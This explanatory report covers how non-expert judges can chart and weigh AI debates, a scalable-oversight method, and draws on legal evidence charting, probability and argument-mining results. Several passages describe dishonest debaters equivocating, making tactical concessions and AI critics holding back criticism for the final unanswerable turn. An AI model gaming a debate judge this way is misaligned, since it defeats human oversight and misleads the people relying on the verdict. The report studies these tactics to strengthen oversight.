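Barnes and colleagues describe the general pattern. A debater argues that X is true and that X implies Y, so Y is true. But X has one meaning that is true but doesn't imply Y, and another that implies Y but is false. The debater uses the first meaning when the opponent disputes that X is true, and the second when the opponent disputes that X implies Y. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which somebody makes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged.

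The judge doesn't have to work out which meaning Bob intended, because both fail on the chart. If he meant 8, the line to the conclusion is broken, and if he meant 9, the entry is false. In 2019 the honest debaters tried to explain this kind of switch in a few hundred characters, but Barnes and colleagues report that it didn't work reliably.

Noticing that an entry needs splitting is harder. A judge who knows no physics may not see that "displacement" has two meanings, and Barnes and colleagues found more than two. The word could refer to a volume of ice or to the water that the ice's weight pushes aside, and to displaced air as well as displaced water. Even "weight" was ambiguous, because the surrounding air holds the ice up very slightly. One warning sign is that an objection and the reply to it both depend on the same word. The judge can then try to write each entry without that word.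 Entries 8 and 9 are easy to write without "displacement", and doing so makes the difference between them obvious.

Yoshimi has another test for whether one claim really disputes another. He turns the disputed claim into a question and asks whether the objection answers it. For example, one person says a computer can think if it passes the Turing test, meaning that people can't tell its conversation from a human's. Another replies that computers can't think because they can't be creative. Both are talking about machine intelligence, but the reply doesn't address whether passing the test is enough. In the ice debate, proposition 2 becomes the question "Does the ice still push aside 100 cm³ of water once the air has gone?" Proposition 9 answers that question, but proposition 8 doesn't.

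### Finding the claim to check

On Alice's side, propositions 4 and 5 join to support 2, and 2 and 3 join to support 1. On Bob's side, 6 and 10 support 7, which supports 8. His argument then needs a line from 8 to 9 and an objection line from 9 to 1. Alice's proposition 11 is an objection to 9 itself, because under the rule in 4 a loss of 0.02 g changes the total by only 0.02 cm³. In proposition 12, she objects to the line between 8 and 9. She accepts that there is more ice under the water but explains why the total is no larger. Wigmore called this kind of argument an explanation.

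Bob never answers 12, so it is a standing objection. American school debaters call this a drop. According to the National Speech & Debate Association's *Big Questions Judge Training Jargon*, a debater who drops an argument early can't respond to it later, and under the *General Debate Judge Guide*, judges should treat a dropped argument as valid even if they disagree with it. This is reasonable in a contest of debating skill but would be a bad rule in an AI debate, where a debater may ignore an argument because it is silly or because there is no space left. A standing objection is only a reason for the judge to look at a claim more closely. Alice never replies to Bob's remark about floats with holes either, but this doesn't weaken her case, because the remark only supports 8, which she accepts.

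To find the claim that decides the debate, the judge can cross out the disputed entries one at a time. Without 9, Bob has no objection to 1, however much ice is under the water. If 9 is true, then 2 is false and Alice's argument fails. Nothing else on Bob's side matters except through 9, so that is the claim to check. (Even if it were true, Bob would have more to do. It describes the moment when the air escapes, and the question is about the level when all the ice has melted.)

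*Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits of a transcript that a judge must inspect to decide correctly, and finds that this number can be small even for complex problems. But the proofs assume that the debaters direct the judge to the part that needs checking. In a transcript like the ice debate, somebody has to find that part first, and one purpose of the chart is to shorten the search.

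A judge can check 9 with a physics textbook or a glass of water. A floating object displaces its own weight in water, so 100 g of ice displaces 100 cm³ with or without the air. If Bob were right and the total grew by 20 cm³, the water in a glass 8 cm across would rise by about 4 mm when the bubble opened, which is enough to see. A judge who checked 8 by mistake would find it true and might trust Bob about the rest.

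When the deciding claim is about a document, the judge should read the passage around the quotation, because an accurate quotation can still mislead. Some debate experiments don't let the judge do this. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes reading-comprehension experiments in which the judge sees only short verified quotes that a debater has chosen. The judge can confirm that the words are in the text but can't read what comes before and after them.

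### Debaters who build the structure themselves

In their 2019 experiments, Barnes and colleagues made the debaters divide up the argument as they went along. Each round starts with a claim that one debater defends and an objection that the other defends. Both write their arguments at the same time, using two to four short claims. Each argument, including the statement it supports, can be at most 250 characters, or about forty words. Each debater then writes objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters. They can object to a particular claim or to the way the claims fit together.

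Each debater concedes or challenges every objection they receive. If they concede one, it becomes part of their own argument. One of the challenged objections becomes the subject of the next round, and the winner of that round wins the debate. Barnes and colleagues had no rule for choosing the objection, so they let the dishonest debater choose, which made the test harder for the honest debater. The rounds continue until no challenged objections remain or the debate reaches a fixed depth. The judge can read the earlier rounds for context but bases the decision on the last one, by asking whether the claim is more accurate and helpful with the objection attached or without it.

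The debaters can also number a piece of text and then refer to it by its number, much as lawyers do with a key list. The judge can trust that the number always stands for the same words, although those words can still have two meanings.

If the ice debate followed these rules, it would probably end with a round on something close to proposition 9, and the judge would have far less to read than six turns of free argument. The rules also require a debater to concede or challenge each objection. A chart drawn afterwards can show that Bob never answered 12 but can't make him answer it. But the chart covers everything in the transcript, including objections that never got a round of their own, and lets the judge see how much each one matters to the original question.

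Concessions proved hard to interpret. When a debate ended because nobody had challenged an objection, the judge was supposed to assume that the conceded objections were probably valid and that there were no other obvious ones. Barnes and colleagues were fairly sure this assumption was wrong. A dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning should try any objection with a better chance than that, and the honest debater should challenge it only if doing so improves their own chances. A concession may therefore be tactical, so it is safer to chart "Alice concedes 8" and "8 is true" as separate judgements.

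Barnes and colleagues also told judges to assume that at least one debater was completely honest, so judges could treat anything both debaters agreed on as true. They acknowledged that the assumption might fail, but reasoned that honesty would still be the best strategy as long as judges preferred an honest debater to a dishonest one. They hadn't settled how this would affect training AI systems. If the judge never rewards a debater for being a little less dishonest, honesty may be hard for a system to learn.

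### Questioning an earlier copy

The short claims made ambiguity worse, because a debater can't define an unfamiliar concept precisely in 250 characters. Barnes and colleagues responded with a form of cross-examination. A debater may send a question of up to 200 characters to a copy of the opponent from just after it wrote the statement being questioned. The copy has no record of the later debate, so it can't tailor its answer to the current state of the argument. The debater can ask the same question about ten times and show the judge whichever answer is most useful.

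In the ice example, Alice asks Bob's earlier copy whether "displacement" means the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. If the copy usually answers "only the ice", she can accept that displacement in this sense increases and attack the step from there to the water level. If it answers "the ice and the air", she can attack the claim that displacement increases, because the air escapes instead of sinking lower. If it gives different answers at different times, she can show the judge both answers as a contradiction. If it refuses to answer, she can rephrase the question and then quote the refusals as evidence of evasion.

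Barnes and colleagues give a simpler example with prime numbers. A dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, when there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7), and that two of them are "between 5 and 10". If "between" includes 5, there are two, but the debater counts 5 twice when adding the primes up to 5. If it doesn't, there is only one. Under cross-examination the dishonest debater has to pick a meaning, so the honest debater knows which part to challenge.

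In the theoretical version of debate, where the judge is a simple computer program, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP. Computer scientists believe NEXP is a much larger class, and even checking a proposed answer to one of its problems can take exponentially long. There is less evidence that cross-examination works in practice. Barnes and colleagues found it promising in several examples but give no success rate. They also suspected that the game has no stable solution, because it rewards a debater for being unpredictable to the opponent while staying consistent with its own copies. That could make training erratic. The Google DeepMind researchers also note that cross-examination doesn't deal with flaws that neither debater can locate.

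People can't be copied, so Barnes and colleagues devised substitutes for copying in human debates. In one, when an answer in cross-examination surprises the questioner, the players go back to an earlier round and replay the debate from there. In another, which they hadn't tried, each debater has a partner who leaves the room and later answers the question knowing only what happened up to the relevant round. AI systems are easier to copy, though doing so still takes resources. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) describes a related method that restores an AI system to an earlier state before every query. Its cost estimates leave out saving and restoring, although with a real model each restoration means copying the model's state.

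A judge with a finished transcript can't question earlier copies of a debater. Writing out the possible meanings of a word is a fair substitute when there are two, as with 8 and 9. A word with a dozen meanings would need a dozen entries, and it would be much better if somebody had asked Bob during the debate which one he meant.

### During the debate or afterwards

Judges of school debates chart arguments as they listen, which they call flowing. The National Speech & Debate Association's *Big Questions Judge Training Flowing Basics* explains how. Each speech gets its own column, and a reply goes directly to the right of the argument it answers. If there is no reply, the judge leaves the space blank. If a later speaker returns to the dropped argument, the judge draws an arrow across the gap. The association tells judges not to try to write down every word, because people talk faster than they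 can write.

A blank space is a quick way to record an unanswered objection, and columns preserve the order of events, which Wigmore's chart loses. Order also matters because debaters can hold arguments back. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes experiments in which AI critics learned to save their best criticism for the final turn, when nobody could answer it. It suggests borrowing a rule from American policy debate that forbids new arguments in the closing speeches. Some commenters doubted that more rules from human debating would help, partly because extra roles make it harder to train a system by having it debate itself. One suggested that each side set out its full case at the start and afterwards respond only to new developments. Whatever the rule, a judge who has noted the turn of each argument can see whether one made in turn 6 could have come in turn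 2.

A chart drawn during the debate is also more useful if the judge can ask questions. A judge who splits 8 from 9 after turn 2 can ask Bob which he means, but after turn 6 it is too late. However, during the debate the judge can't yet know which arguments will matter, and will record many that don't. Yoshimi reports that live discussions tend to drift off the point by the second or third round. He prefers to map what he calls the deep structure of a debate, which is what remains after careful analysis has removed repetition and irrelevance. That suited his material, since he and his colleagues extracted 801 arguments from more than 400 articles and books over five years.

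For a written AI debate, it seems sensible to keep a key list while reading and draw the lines at the end. The list preserves the timing and shows the blanks, and the judge mostly draws lines for arguments that have survived. The judge can also pause a debate between AI systems to catch up, which isn't possible in a school debate. Very short transcripts may not need a chart. In the human experiments of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, each debater had three turns of at most 100 words, so a whole debate ran to about 600 words at most.

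The level of detail can vary within one chart. Each box on Yoshimi's maps contains a whole argument, and he notes that every box could have its own diagram of premises and conclusions. A judge could chart a long transcript the same way, with one box for each main argument and a detailed key list only for the argument on which the debaters can't agree. In the ice debate, Bob's sentence about displacement needed dividing because the two sides gave different answers to it. 6 doesn't need dividing further, since both sides accept that the air escapes.

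### The judge's chart or the debaters'

A judge who draws the chart has to understand each step well enough to place it, and neither debater controls the wording. But the judge knows the least about the subject, and so may miss an ambiguity or write an entry that makes a good argument look weak. The debaters know the subject but want to win. In 2019, dishonest debaters did well when they set the framework for a question, and whoever writes the key list is well placed to do that.

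AI debaters can produce entries in a fixed format. In the system in *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026), they label evidence, assumptions, definitions and admitted unknowns separately. The definition label would have been useful in the ice debate, since Bob would have had to define displacement before relying on it. The system also requires every challenge to name the kind of attack it makes, such as that a definition is too broad or that it is too narrow. Neither of these attacks quite fits a debater who keeps switching between two acceptable definitions. To show the switch, the opponent has to compare two places in the argument.

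Debaters also do some of the charting already. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), they are instructed to list the opponent's criticisms of their argument before writing a reply. If the judge could see these lists, any listed criticism missing from the reply would be an obvious candidate for a standing objection. Debaters might write shorter lists, though, if they knew the judge would read them.

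One way to combine the two is to let each debater write the entries for their own statements and let the other debater challenge the wording. The judge can use any entry they agree on as it stands. If they disagree, the judge keeps both versions under separate numbers, as with 8 and 9. The judge draws all the lines. A dishonest debater could object to every entry to waste time. Barnes and colleagues worried about the same tactic in their own rules, since a losing debater may be happy to cause confusion and force a draw. Limiting the number of challenges would help, and so would keeping the original sentence next to each entry. The judge could also ask a language model that takes no part in the debate to draft the chart, but that creates different problems.

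### Recording how the judge decided

The chart can also record the judge's reasoning. School debate judges do a simple version of this on the ballot. Under "reason for decision", they write which arguments won the round and how the winning team made them seem the most important.

In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues propose a much fuller record. They would store the complete dialogue in order, label each passage with its speaker and stage, and link each piece of evidence to its source and to the place where a debater used it. The judge would give a verdict with reasons in ordinary language, and the researchers would note how much the judge knew about the subject. Liu and colleagues find that existing collections of debates seldom contain all of this, which makes it hard to tell what influenced a verdict.

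The researchers want the data mainly for studying bias. Records of each speech's position could be used to look for anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to whatever comes first. Details about the sources could be used to look for a halo effect, where an impressive author or a technical style makes an argument seem better than it is. The blueprint is a plan for collecting data and reports no results. The project's page, *Models of Humans for Adjudicating AI Debate*, describes experiments that move the same advantage from one side of a debate to the other to see whether the winner changes. The researchers were aiming for a first version of the dataset and analysis by September 2026.

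Judges who write down their reasons at the end of a debate may not know why they decided as they did, and a larger dataset won't fix that. Marks on a chart would provide a more detailed record, especially if the judge makes them during the debate and doesn't erase the old ones. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate*, judges chose an answer and rated their confidence from 0 to 100 before and after reading. A judge could do the same for a single entry on the chart. Suppose that a judge of the ice debate thinks entry 9 is probably true after turn 2, changes their mind after turn 5, and still decides for Bob. A researcher would then know that Bob's argument about displacement probably didn't win him the debate, and could ask the judge what did.

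## How to weigh the evidence on a chart

After charting a debate, a judge still has to reach a verdict. This was easy in the ice debate, because the answer depended on one claim that the judge could settle with a glass of water. Another chart may show six lines of support for an answer and four against it, with no claim the judge can look up. The judge can then assess the chart as a whole, rate each step as strong or weak, assign probabilities to the steps, or have a computer apply fixed rules to the lines.

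### Overall judgment and marks in words

Overall judgment is the easiest method for a non-expert because it needs no arithmetic. The judge can also consider things that aren't on the chart, which matters to people who think evidence can only be judged as a whole. But nobody can trace the verdict back to the chart, so if the judge forgot the one standing objection that mattered, nobody could tell.

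With Wigmore's dots, question marks and doubled arrowheads, the judge has to mark how strong each step is, and a second judge can see where they differ. But as Schum notes, Wigmore expressed the strength of the steps only in words and never explained how to combine them. If a chain has a strong step, a doubtful one and another strong one, the judge has no rule for deciding whether the whole chain is doubtful or worthless. "Strong" can also mean either that a source is reliable or that the fact would be important if the source were right, and these combine in a way that few people would guess.

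### Likelihood ratios and unreliable sources

Judges can use probabilities to make explicit how they combine evidence. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of that evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. A ratio of 1 means that the evidence is equally likely either way, so it doesn't help the judge decide whether the claim is true. Evidence with a ratio above 1 supports the claim, and evidence with a ratio below 1 counts against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes such ratios as a common measure of how relevant evidence is at trial.

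Bayes' rule says how the ratio should change a person's opinion:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

A judge who thinks a claim is as likely as not has odds of 1 to 1. Evidence with a ratio of 100 raises them to 100 to 1, or about 99%. The same evidence would bring a judge who started at 1 to 100 only to even odds. So two judges can agree completely about the evidence and still disagree about the verdict.

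Now suppose that an event has a probability of 0.5 if the claim is true and 0.005 if it is false, which is a ratio of 100. The judge hasn't seen the event and has only a source's report of it. The source reports the event 95% of the time when it happens and 5% of the time when it doesn't. It seems natural to take about 5% off the ratio, but counting cases gives a very different answer:

| Out of 20,000 cases of each kind | Claim true | Claim false |
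|---|---|---|
| The event happens | 10,000 | 100 |
| Correct reports of the event | 9,500 | 95 |
| False reports of the event | 500 | 995 |
| All reports of the event | 10,000 | 1,090 |

The report's ratio is 10,000 divided by 1,090, or about 9.2. When the claim is false, the event is so rare that false reports outnumber correct ones by more than ten to one. With a source that is right 99% of the time and makes false reports 1% of the time, the ratio is about 33.6. The general formula is:

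ratio of the report = [*p*(*h* − *f*) + *f*] ÷ [*q*(*h* − *f*) + *f*]

Here *p* is the probability of the event if the claim is true, and *q* is its probability if the claim is false. The source reports the event at rate *h* when it happens and at rate *f* when it doesn't.

Schum spent decades working out such formulas for chains of inference. Schum and Martin (1982), in *Formal and Empirical Research on Cascaded Inference in Jurisprudence*, extended them to witnesses who contradict, repeat or reinforce each other. They also showed that the ratio for a report depends on how rare the event is, as well as on the event's own ratio. If the event above had probabilities of 0.05 and 0.0005, its own ratio would still be 100, but a report of it from the 95% source would have a ratio of only 1.9.

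False reports also weaken evidence more than missed events do. A source that never misses the event but makes false reports 5% of the time gives a ratio of 9.6, while one that misses the event 5% of the time but makes false reports only 0.1% of the time gives 83. A judge who can ask only one question about a source should therefore ask how often it would make the same report if the report were false.

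A debater may assert that the event happened whether or not it did, in which case *h* and *f* are equal and the ratio is 1. The hope behind AI debate is that an opponent who can expose false assertions will make them rarer. Until that is clear, judges are safer giving weight only to what the debater couldn't have produced as easily if the claim were false, such as a quotation they can check in context. Schum and Martin's formulas also justify giving extra weight to testimony that goes against a witness's own preference. This would apply to a sincere concession, but not to a tactical one. Schum and Martin also found that silence can be stronger evidence than an answer, so how much an unanswered objection should count depends on how likely a debater with a good answer would have been to withhold it.

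### Long chains

Suppose an answer depends on ten independent steps, all of them needed, and the judge is 95% sure of each. The probability that all ten hold is 0.95 to the tenth power, or about 60%. With twenty steps, it is about 36%. Even if a debater convinces the judge of every step, the whole argument may be not much more likely to hold than to fail.

The calculation is easy to misuse. If all ten steps depended on the same assumption, so that they all held or all failed together, the figure would be 95%. The 60% is the probability that the argument works, not the probability that its conclusion is true, since a conclusion can be true for other reasons. Tillers (2013), in *Inference Networks*, reprints his 1983 criticism of the legal scholar Edmund Morgan, who multiplied probabilities along a chain of evidence to get the probability of the claim at the top. Tillers argued that this is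 almost certainly wrong, because what matters is how much more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. He drew on Schum's finding that very slight doubts about a source can destroy most of the value of extremely strong evidence. In the example above, a source that was wrong 5% of the time reduced the evidence's ratio by more than 90%.

Schum and Martin showed that the testimony at the bottom of a chain can fail to support the conclusion, or even count against it, although each step taken separately favours it. This can happen when a step depends on something further up the chain as well as on the step next to it, for example when a guilty defendant's friends are the people most likely to testify. The problem doesn't arise if each step depends only on the step next to it. In that case, a weak step reduces the support for the conclusion by the same amount wherever it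 is in the chain.

### Copies, and why counting branches misleads

A chart with two supporting branches looks stronger than a chart with one. How much stronger depends on where the branches come from. Suppose that the judge has one report with a ratio of 9.2 and receives another that would have the same ratio alone:

| The second report | Combined ratio | Probability of the claim, starting from even odds |
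|---|---|---|
| Independent source, separate event | About 84 | 98.8% |
| Independent source, same event | About 65 | 98.5% |
| Copy of the first report | 9.2 | 90.2% |

Independent ratios multiply, which gives 84. Reports of the same event give a slightly lower combined ratio, because any number of them can at most convince the judge that the event happened, and the event itself has a ratio of 100. A second report that copies the first adds nothing. A plain tree could show all three kinds of second report as identical boxes with identical lines.

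*The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) describes the harm a false assumption of independence did in the British case of Sally Clark, whose two babies died suddenly in the late 1990s. Sir Roy Meadow, an expert witness, took the chance of one such unexplained death as 1 in 8,500 and squared it to get 1 in 73 million for two. But children in one family share genes and a home, so a second death may be far more likely after a first. The figure was also presented as the chance that Clark hadn't killed them. Even a correct figure would have been the probability of two such deaths if she were innocent. That has to be compared with the probability of a mother murdering two babies, which is also tiny. In *On Reporting Likelihood Ratio's of Exhaustive and Non-Exhaustive Hypotheses about Rare Events*, Mackor and Prakken suggest from two case studies that people make fewer mistakes when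 the rarity of both explanations goes into the starting odds than when the rarity of one goes into the likelihood ratio.

Counting branches also treats them as equally strong. It takes about 23 independent branches with a ratio of 1.1 to match one with a ratio of 9.2, so a debater who lists many weak points can fill a chart without proving much. Branches may also be incompatible. Tillers gives the example of two lines of evidence about an accident that have force only if it happened at two different times, so the judge has to choose between them and can't add them up.

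Schum and Martin tested whether people notice such problems. Twenty students at Rice University, none of whom had taken a college course in probability, read evidence from twelve invented criminal cases over five and a half weeks. They weighed it in three ways, giving one likelihood ratio for a whole case, then one for each main witness, and finally separate probabilities for the steps behind each witness's testimony, which a computer combined.

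When two witnesses said the same thing, the students' ratings gave the second about as much weight as the first, but their answers to the detailed questions implied that the second deserved clearly less. The students handled contradictions worse. In 57 of 120 comparisons, they either gave no weight to a witness who contradicted an earlier one or counted that witness as supporting the earlier one, although their own detailed answers pointed the other way. A student's judgment of the whole case favoured the same side as that student's combined witness ratings in only 132 of 240 comparisons.

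The researchers had no correct answers to compare with, so the experiment measured consistency, not accuracy. Still, it suggests that people judging a debate could improve their judgments with little effort by asking how much each new branch adds for someone who already believes the earlier ones.

### Bayesian networks

The detailed method becomes a Bayesian network when you treat the whole chart this way. Each proposition is a node with a table of probabilities, and software calculates how evidence about one node changes the probabilities of the others. Schum regards Wigmore's charts as the first networks of this general kind. Wigmore drew his arrows upwards from evidence to conclusion, but in many modern networks they run from a possible cause to the evidence it would produce.

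A yes-or-no node needs one probability for each combination of answers from the yes-or-no nodes with arrows into it. That means one number if there are no arrows, two for one arrow, four for two, and 1,024 for ten. A network of twenty propositions with at most two arrows into each needs no more than 80 numbers, while a table covering every combination of the twenty would need more than a million. The network needs fewer because it leaves out arrows, and each missing arrow is an assumption that two things don't affect each other directly. If one source copied another and nobody drew the arrow between them, the software will double-count just as the students did.

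Schum and Kadane used networks in their study of Sacco and Vanzetti. Of their 395 items of evidence, 226 came from the trial and 169 from later years. They divided the chart into 28 sectors, including one for what witnesses said about Sacco at the time of the shooting. Lewis Peiser identified Sacco as a man he had seen from the window of the shoe factory where he worked, above the street. Another witness, Wade, would say only that he had seen a man who looked like Sacco. If Peiser was right, Wade's testimony adds nothing, because a man who looked like Sacco was certainly there. Wade's testimony matters only to the extent that the judge doubts Peiser, so the formula for its likelihood ratio includes Peiser's reliability.

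A fellow worker testified that Peiser had dived under a workbench when the shots began, which was good reason to doubt his identification of Sacco. The workbench testimony makes a mistaken identification more likely, though it isn't direct evidence about who killed the guard. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose there was a 10% chance that Sacco would have been at the scene if he wasn't the killer, and an 80% chance that Peiser would identify him if he was there. If Peiser had a 10% chance of identifying Sacco when he wasn't there, the identification would be 4.7 times as likely if Sacco was the killer as if he wasn't. If the workbench raises that 10% to 40%, the ratio falls to 1.8.

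Statistics couldn't supply the real figures because the events happened only once. Schum argues that evidence such as the workbench still gives people a reasonable basis for judging the figures. He and Kadane tried many sets of numbers, representing different views of the witnesses, and worked out what each implied. Schum observes that large changes in the numbers sometimes barely affected the result, while a tiny change sometimes affected it drastically.

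A complete network is probably too much for a judge of an AI debate. In the Rice experiment, each student supplied 332 probabilities for 60 pieces of testimony, or about five and a half for each piece. At that rate, the 164 items that bore directly on the case against Sacco and Vanzetti would need about 900. The judge would also have to guess most of these numbers while knowing less about the subject than the debaters, and a result such as 93.7% would look more precise than the guesses justify.

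A judge can more realistically use the formula for a report on only the piece of evidence that decides the debate. This takes four numbers, and the judge can then vary the one they know least about. In the earlier example, if the source makes false reports between 1% and 10% of the time, the ratio is between about 33 and 5, so a judge who began at even odds ends up between 97% and 83% sure. The verdict is the same throughout that range, so nobody needs to argue about the exact figure. If the verdict did change, the judge would know to investigate the false-report rate next.

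### Rules that a computer applies to the chart

Some programs reach a result without the user entering probabilities. *Visualizing Carneades Argument Graphs* (Gordon, 2007) describes a model called Carneades, in which the user accepts or rejects the statements at the bottom of a chart and chooses a standard of proof for the rest. Under the "best argument" standard, a statement passes if at least one argument for it has premises that hold and outranks every argument against it whose premises also hold. The program colours in the statements that pass, but it doesn't rank the arguments. Gordon imagines a jury discussing the ranking while the software shows what follows from each proposal. Non-experts can manage this task, though ranking the arguments is the hardest part.

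Gordon tried this on the motive branch of the Umilian chart, with a simple scale of strong and ordinary arguments. Proposition 9, that Jedrusik had wronged Umilian with a false accusation, failed. Proposition 8, that Umilian wanted revenge, still passed because 19 and 20 supported it. But 19 is the claim that daily contact made the wound rankle, and there is no wound if 9 fails. The program followed its rules correctly, but the chart didn't show that 19 depends on 9. The program also accepted the charge that Umilian killed Jedrusik on evidence of motive alone, because nobody had entered an argument against it. "Best argument" is a much lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt, which Gordon says nobody had yet modelled formally.

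A newer method replaces the user's ranking with scores. Misra, Orvieto and colleagues (2026), in *GRASP*, ask a language model how strongly each argument in a debate attacks every other one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Every argument starts with a strength of 1. A formula then recalculates the strengths again and again until they settle:

new strength = (1 + 0.6 × total strength of defenders) ÷ (1 + total strength of attackers)

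Each attacker or defender counts in proportion to how strongly it attacks or defends. The method's full name mentions support, but in the main experiments a "defender" is just an argument that attacks an attacker. The ice debate shows how this works if we keep only propositions 1, 9 and 11 and assume that each attack has full strength and runs in one direction. In the last row, Bob falsely replies to 11 that the trapped air weighs 20 g, and Alice has no turn left to answer.

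| Arguments so far | Strength of 1 (Alice: level unchanged) | Strength of 9 (Bob: more water pushed aside) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 attacks 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 11 attacks 9 | 1.07 | 0.50 |
| Bob's false reply attacks 11 | 0.63 | 1.07 |

Bob's false claim scores higher because he spoke last. The formula doesn't account for the fact that the air doesn't weigh 20 g, and it gives an unanswered argument full strength for the same reason that a school debate judge credits a dropped one.

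Misra and colleagues tested the method on 7,000 arguments that five language models had written for 300 debates about public policy and similar questions. Six other models acted as judges. When these ranked the arguments directly from the text, any two of them put about a third of all pairs of arguments in opposite orders. When each model scored only the attacks and the formula ranked the arguments, this fell to 19%. Agreement rose from 0.31–0.34 to 0.62 on the usual scale, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. One argument for requiring search warrants ranked anywhere from 5th to 20th when the models judged the text directly, but with GRASP it came first for five models and second for the sixth. Explaining to the models what the formula is meant to measure didn't produce the same improvement, and in debates with several turns it made agreement much worse.

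The greater agreement is useful to somebody who wants a repeatable ranking. However, the rankings had a correlation of about −0.96 with the total attack on each argument, so sorting the arguments from least to most attacked would give nearly the same order. Defence made more difference on small artificial graphs, where GRASP broke 0.3% of the researchers' ordering rules, compared with 7.1% when they switched defence off.

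The researchers also compared GRASP with people's votes in 5,717 online debates, using a smaller language model to score the attacks. GRASP picked the side that voters found more convincing 49.3% of the time, no better than chance. They take this as a sign that surviving attacks is different from persuading people, and they state that GRASP doesn't measure truth or factual validity either. Their main experiment couldn't have shown that it does, because a motion such as breaking up technology monopolies has no known right answer. Six models may also agree because they make the same mistakes about which argument attacks which. To find out whether such a ranking helps a judge reach the right answer, someone would have to test it on debates where the answer is known and one side is arguing for a falsehood.

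## How to use and check a chart drawn by a language model

GRASP and similar methods start from arguments that someone has already separated. Separating the arguments in a long transcript can take a person hours, but a language model is much faster. Bhargava, Tonelli and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Structure Prediction in Online Conversations*, timed a mid-sized open model at about 38 seconds for a conversation of around 300 tokens (words or parts of words). A judge with ten minutes could therefore get a chart almost at once, but would still need to check how far to trust it.

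### From transcript to chart

Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, divide the charting into small steps, each with its own instructions to the model. The model lists the statements that belong to the argument, merges repeats and rewrites each statement so that it makes sense alone. It then picks out the main conclusion, looks for statements that support or attack it, and repeats the search for each of those statements. A statement can enter the chart only once during this search, so no claim can support itself. In further steps, the model attaches leftover statements, classifies reasons as working jointly or separately, and adds unstated premises, including generalisations. It also separates objections that deny a claim from those that explain it away without denying it, as Wigmore's symbols do.

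Merging and rewriting save the judge a lot of reading, but they would be risky in the ice debate. Propositions 8 and 9 both come from Bob's sentence about displacement, so a model told to merge statements that make the same point might well combine them. If it rewrites "the displacement increases" more clearly, the new wording will keep only one of the two meanings, and the judge may never learn about the other.

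Such changes are easier to notice when each entry is linked to its source passage. *GroundWork* (Vink, Kim and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that charts collections of documents using Toulmin's scheme. Each entry taken from a document keeps a link to its passage, and the program marks a general rule as inferred if it is not stated in any document. The model can propose changes to the chart, but a person must accept them before they enter the working version.

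*AMTAIR*, a prototype for charting arguments about AI risk, extracts the structure before the probabilities so that a person can check the structure first. The probabilities need checking too. In the prototype's own demonstration, the source text says that when it rains, "we usually don't run the sprinkler", and the system turns this into a probability of about 1% that the sprinkler runs when it rains. That figure isn't in the text, and "usually" could just as well mean 20%.

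### How accurate the charts are

Researchers score a model's chart by comparing it with one that people drew. Precision is the share of items in the model's chart that match the human chart. Recall is the share of items in the human chart that also appear in the model's chart. F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1, which is high only if both are high.

Pirozelli and colleagues tested their system on 42 short arguments from a textbook and on longer essays by students. Bhargava and colleagues used discussions from the BBC programme *Question Time*, Reddit comments on the 2016 US presidential debates, and conversations between players of a mystery game. Sanayei, Vesic and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Judge Debates?*, gave models the separated arguments from *Twelve Angry Men*, a play about a jury, to rank by strength, and in some of the tests also asked them to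 list the links. The scores for finding links are mostly much lower than those for finding claims:

| Material | Finding claims | Finding links |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook arguments | F1 0.76 | 81% correct where the claims matched |
| Student essays, exact wording required | F1 0.33 | F1 0.004 |
| *Question Time* | Precision 0.51, recall 0.64 | Precision 0.44, recall 0.22 |
| Reddit comments | Precision 0.65, recall 0.65 | Precision 0.41, recall 0.17 |
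| Mystery game | Precision 0.34, recall 0.43 | Precision 0.27, recall 0.08 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, act with 11 arguments | Supplied | F1 0.71 |
| *Twelve Angry Men*, acts with 33 and 39 arguments | Supplied | F1 0.54 and 0.56 |

Suppose a *Question Time* discussion contains 100 links. At the rates in the table, the model would draw 50 lines. Of these, 22 would match the people's chart, and the model would miss the other 78 links. Some of the mismatches are harmless, because a line counts as wrong if the model divides the text at very different places from the people. The essay test was stricter and required exactly the same wording, so the score for links is almost zero. When Pirozelli and colleagues supplied the correct claims, the score rose to 0.23.

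Bhargava and colleagues found that the models mostly joined neighbouring statements and often failed to connect a reply with something said much earlier. The models were much better at labelling a link as support or attack once they had paired the right statements. In an AI debate, the answer to an objection may come several turns later. If the model misses that link, the chart will show the judge an answered objection as if it were unanswered.

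Models have had trouble with longer and deeper arguments for some time. In *Parsing Graphical Summaries from Argumentative Dialogues* (2024), Clayton, Damonte and Gaizauskas trained models on 590 online debates and found that accuracy fell when the charts included replies to arguments as well as arguments about the main topic. Adding a single level caused that drop, and the ice debate has more levels than that.

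Larger models do better when the task is easier. *Evaluating LLM-Driven Summarisation of Parliamentary Debates with Computational Argumentation* (Cunningham, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could tell if one argument supported another, attacked it or did neither, using 481 pairs from the European Parliament. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 74% of the time, compared with 21% for a small model trained for such tasks. Human coders agreed on 76.6% of pairs, so two careful people would also draw somewhat different charts.

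Models can also find claims in research papers quite well. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), three models voted on whether each of 60 sentences contained a claim, and the vote reached an F1 of 0.889. The vote agreed with the majority of human readers about as well as the least consistent of the three readers agreed with the other two. The models tended to find more claims in a sentence than people did. Extra claims would clutter a chart, but they are easier to fix than missing ones.

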